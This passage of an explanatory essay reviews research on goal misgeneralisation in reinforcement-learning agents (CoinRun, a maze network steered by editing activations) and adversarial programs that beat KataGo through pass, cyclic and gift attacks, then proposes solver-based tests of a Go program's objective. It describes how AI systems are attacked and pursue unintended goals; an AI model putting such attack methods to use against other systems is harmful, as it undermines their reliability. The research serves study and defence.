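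A little variety in training can prevent some of these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and others found it was enough to spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

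Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and something must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Self-play in Go probably meets both, since the winner usually has more territory, safer groups and fewer captured stones. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore possible in a Go program, but this is not evidence that it has happened.

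### A maze network with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of the maze networks. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

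The team collected about 5,000 mazes with a square where the two routes divide. The network went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese mattered even after the team took the number of steps into account. This is odd if the network is simply trying to reach the cheese efficiently, because the length of the walk depends only on the number of steps.

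Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. One could also say it has a single objective that weighs the cheese against the corner. Both descriptions fit their results and predict the same routes.

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The team found 11 channels with high values near the cheese. To test whether the network used them, the team replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's location.

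The team could also redirect the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the place on the board that the activation represented. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

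Changing the suspected representation of the cheese changed where the agent went, which is stronger evidence about a goal than a probe provides. The method would be difficult to apply to Go because winning has no location on the board that an experimenter could change on its own, as they can move the cheese in the maze. Changing who is winning means changing the stones, the komi or the player to move. The method seems better suited to studying an intermediate aim, such as capturing a particular group.

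### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could get the network's output for any position but had no access to its parameters.

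The first attack won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, where a human would consider them dead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so it lost.

A spectator could reasonably infer from this result that the network had a different objective, winning by the counting that people use, which removes dead stones, but it may just have had a habit of passing once the boundaries looked settled. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome.

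They then trained a new attacker against this protected version. It learned a cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones that the attacker surrounds and captures. KataGo could easily save the ring if it reacted in time, but it usually doesn't. With 4,096 simulations, or visits, per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

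The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo received two stones in the match he won.

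### A different objective or a wrong judgement?

The evidence from the cyclic attack clearly favours misjudgement over goal misgeneralisation as the explanation for KataGo's loss. The loss could pass for goal misgeneralisation under a simple test of competence, because KataGo plays competently and reaches a winning position before it blunders.

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning through the games. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. If KataGo had been giving up the win to pursue another goal, its estimate should have been low when it chose the losing moves.

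It is also hard to name a rival objective that would favour these moves. When KataGo loses a huge group, it loses the game, dozens of points and many stones, so a program playing for margin or captures should have saved the ring too. None of the usual candidates fits the moves, although Armstrong and Mindermann's result guarantees that we can always invent an objective that does.

KataGo also evaluated the decisive positions more accurately, and lost less often, when it searched with more visits. We would expect this if it was failing to foresee the capture. If it preferred to lose this way, more search should have made it better at doing so.

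KataGo's value estimate tracks winning in positions simple enough for the network to evaluate correctly, but fails where the danger is further off. One could object that the network may instead track something that usually accompanies winning, such as groups that look well connected, and that the search maximises that. The critic in CoinRun made a mistake of this kind when it gave high values to the wall. But the CoinRun agent keeps jumping at the wall with the coin behind it, whereas KataGo's estimate drops as soon as the capture is obvious.

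The network's internals fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations differed clearly in a few channels at layer 26. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests they are involved in recognising the ring. The team didn't work out what these channels compute.

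### Why the weakness survives training against it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced the type of network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. All the defended programs lost to new attacks:

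| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without that rule. As with the ring, the move is bad under any sensible objective, so it is most likely an error.

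The vision transformer reached professional strength but still lost to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that always plays an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never reach the positions that would correct those blind spots.

Adding the missing situations worked much better in CoinRun than in Go. The CoinRun agent could already reach any part of the level, and a few misplaced coins were enough to show it which part mattered. KataGo has to learn to read a family of shapes, and what it learns from some doesn't carry over well to others. This difference fits the view that the CoinRun agent had the wrong objective and KataGo lacks a skill, but it is weak evidence because the games are so different.

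### Perfect play as a measuring stick

In most Go positions nobody knows the best move, so it is hard to show that a program has made a mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) avoids this problem by using two games that a computer can solve exactly.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. The team trained small AlphaZero-style programs on both games and compared their moves with those of perfect solvers. The team calls such programs superhuman but reports no games against people, so the study compares strong play with perfect play.

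In Connect Four, the program matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) and made at least one non-matching move in each of 60 games. The mismatches include both real errors and moves that affected only how long the game would last. This is because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, while the program's training rewarded only the result. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in detail, the solver marks 8 of the first 32 moves as wrong. Five of them changed the result that perfect play would lead to, and the other three only made a win slower or a loss faster.

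The Chomp solver counts only wins and losses, so a wrong move there is a genuine error. In the printed games on square boards, the program played perfectly. Its first move left only the top row and the left-hand column, and it then mirrored each of its opponent's moves. This strategy doesn't work on 9-by-10 or 10-by-11 boards, where the program's first move gave up the win in all 60 games. When a winning move existed, the program found one 60.9% of the time on the 9-by-10 board and 47.4% of the time on the 10-by-11 board.

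A solver lets us separate a program's errors from odd moves that may reveal its goal. A move that is bad under every objective we are considering is an error and is not evidence of the program's goal, but a move that is best under one objective and worse under another can count as evidence for the first. Without the solver, we would have to rely on a strong program's evaluation, which may contain the same mistake.

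The solvers also show how self-play can preserve errors. In 814 Connect Four positions, the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but won from 117 of them because the opponent blundered. When this happens in training, the program learns from a lost position labelled as a win (+1). Something similar may have happened with KataGo's rings, if neither copy had learned to capture them.

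A system can play complete games perfectly and still make mistakes in other positions. Kong and colleagues trained another version with hints from the solver, and it made no mistakes in 60 complete games on the 10 by 11 Chomp board. But it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

### A fair test for a Go program

These studies suggest a way to test whether a Go program plays only to win, only to maximize its margin, or for a mixture of the two. The test should use late endgames small enough for a solver to compute the exact result of every move.

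There is a complication that is easy to miss. With perfect play on both sides, the move with the best margin always wins if any move does, because every win has a better margin than every loss. A perfect margin player would therefore never give up a won game, and a solved position can't force it to choose between margin and victory. Such positions can only reveal indifference, through the same komi test as for endgame puzzles:

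| Position | Plays only to win | Plays for margin or a mixture | Misjudges the endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensible moves win | No preference | Best-scoring move | Same inferior move |
| Only the best-scoring move wins | Best-scoring move | Best-scoring move | Same inferior move |
| All moves lose | No preference | Best-scoring move | Same inferior move |

To separate margin from a mixture, the test needs risk, which an opponent with a known error rate can supply. Suppose a safe move wins by 0.5 points for certain. A gamble wins by 20.5 if the opponent makes a mistake, which happens with probability *q*, and otherwise loses by 1.5. Under the mixed objective described earlier, with *w* as the value of one point, the two moves are worth

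$$U_{\text{safe}} = 1 + 0.5w, \qquad U_{\text{gamble}} = 2q - 1 + w(22q - 1.5)$$

and the gamble is better when

$$q > \frac{1 + w}{1 + 11w}$$

A program that plays only to win has *w* = 0 and gambles only if the mistake is certain. One that plays only for margin gambles once *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A program with *w* = 0.013, roughly the weight KataGo gives a point near its predicted score, switches at about 89%, or slightly higher if we account for the flattening of KataGo's score term. The tester can raise *q* in steps, note where the program switches, and calculate *w* from that value.

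The program's search must use the right value of *q*. KataGo's search normally models the opponent as a player like KataGo, so if it avoided a gamble, that would show only that the search predicted a correct reply. To fix this, the tested program's search can take the opponent's replies from a list with known probabilities, much as the search in Wang and colleagues' attacker took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network.

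To avoid mistaking errors for preferences, the tester should compare the program's estimates with the solver's for both moves, and count a choice only if both estimates are about right. Repeating the test with more visits would also help, since an error should usually fade while a preference should remain. But more visits alone aren't enough, because the cyclic weakness persisted even at 10 million visits.

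The komi tests should also be run on the network without search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that search hides. The gambling test wouldn't be fair for the network alone, because the network has no input for the opponent's error rate. A better test would resemble CoinRun, using solved positions in which the side with more captures or larger connected groups is losing. If the network's estimates and moves consistently followed captures instead of the result, capturing would be a good candidate for its effective objective.

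People will probably not think of all the revealing positions, just as nobody reported the cyclic weakness in the three years after KataGo's release. Researchers could train an attacker to search for them by rewarding it for reaching positions where the program correctly estimates the result of each move and still chooses one that is less likely to win. If the attacker found none after as much training as the cyclic attack took, that would be better evidence that the program plays to win than another million ordinary games would be.
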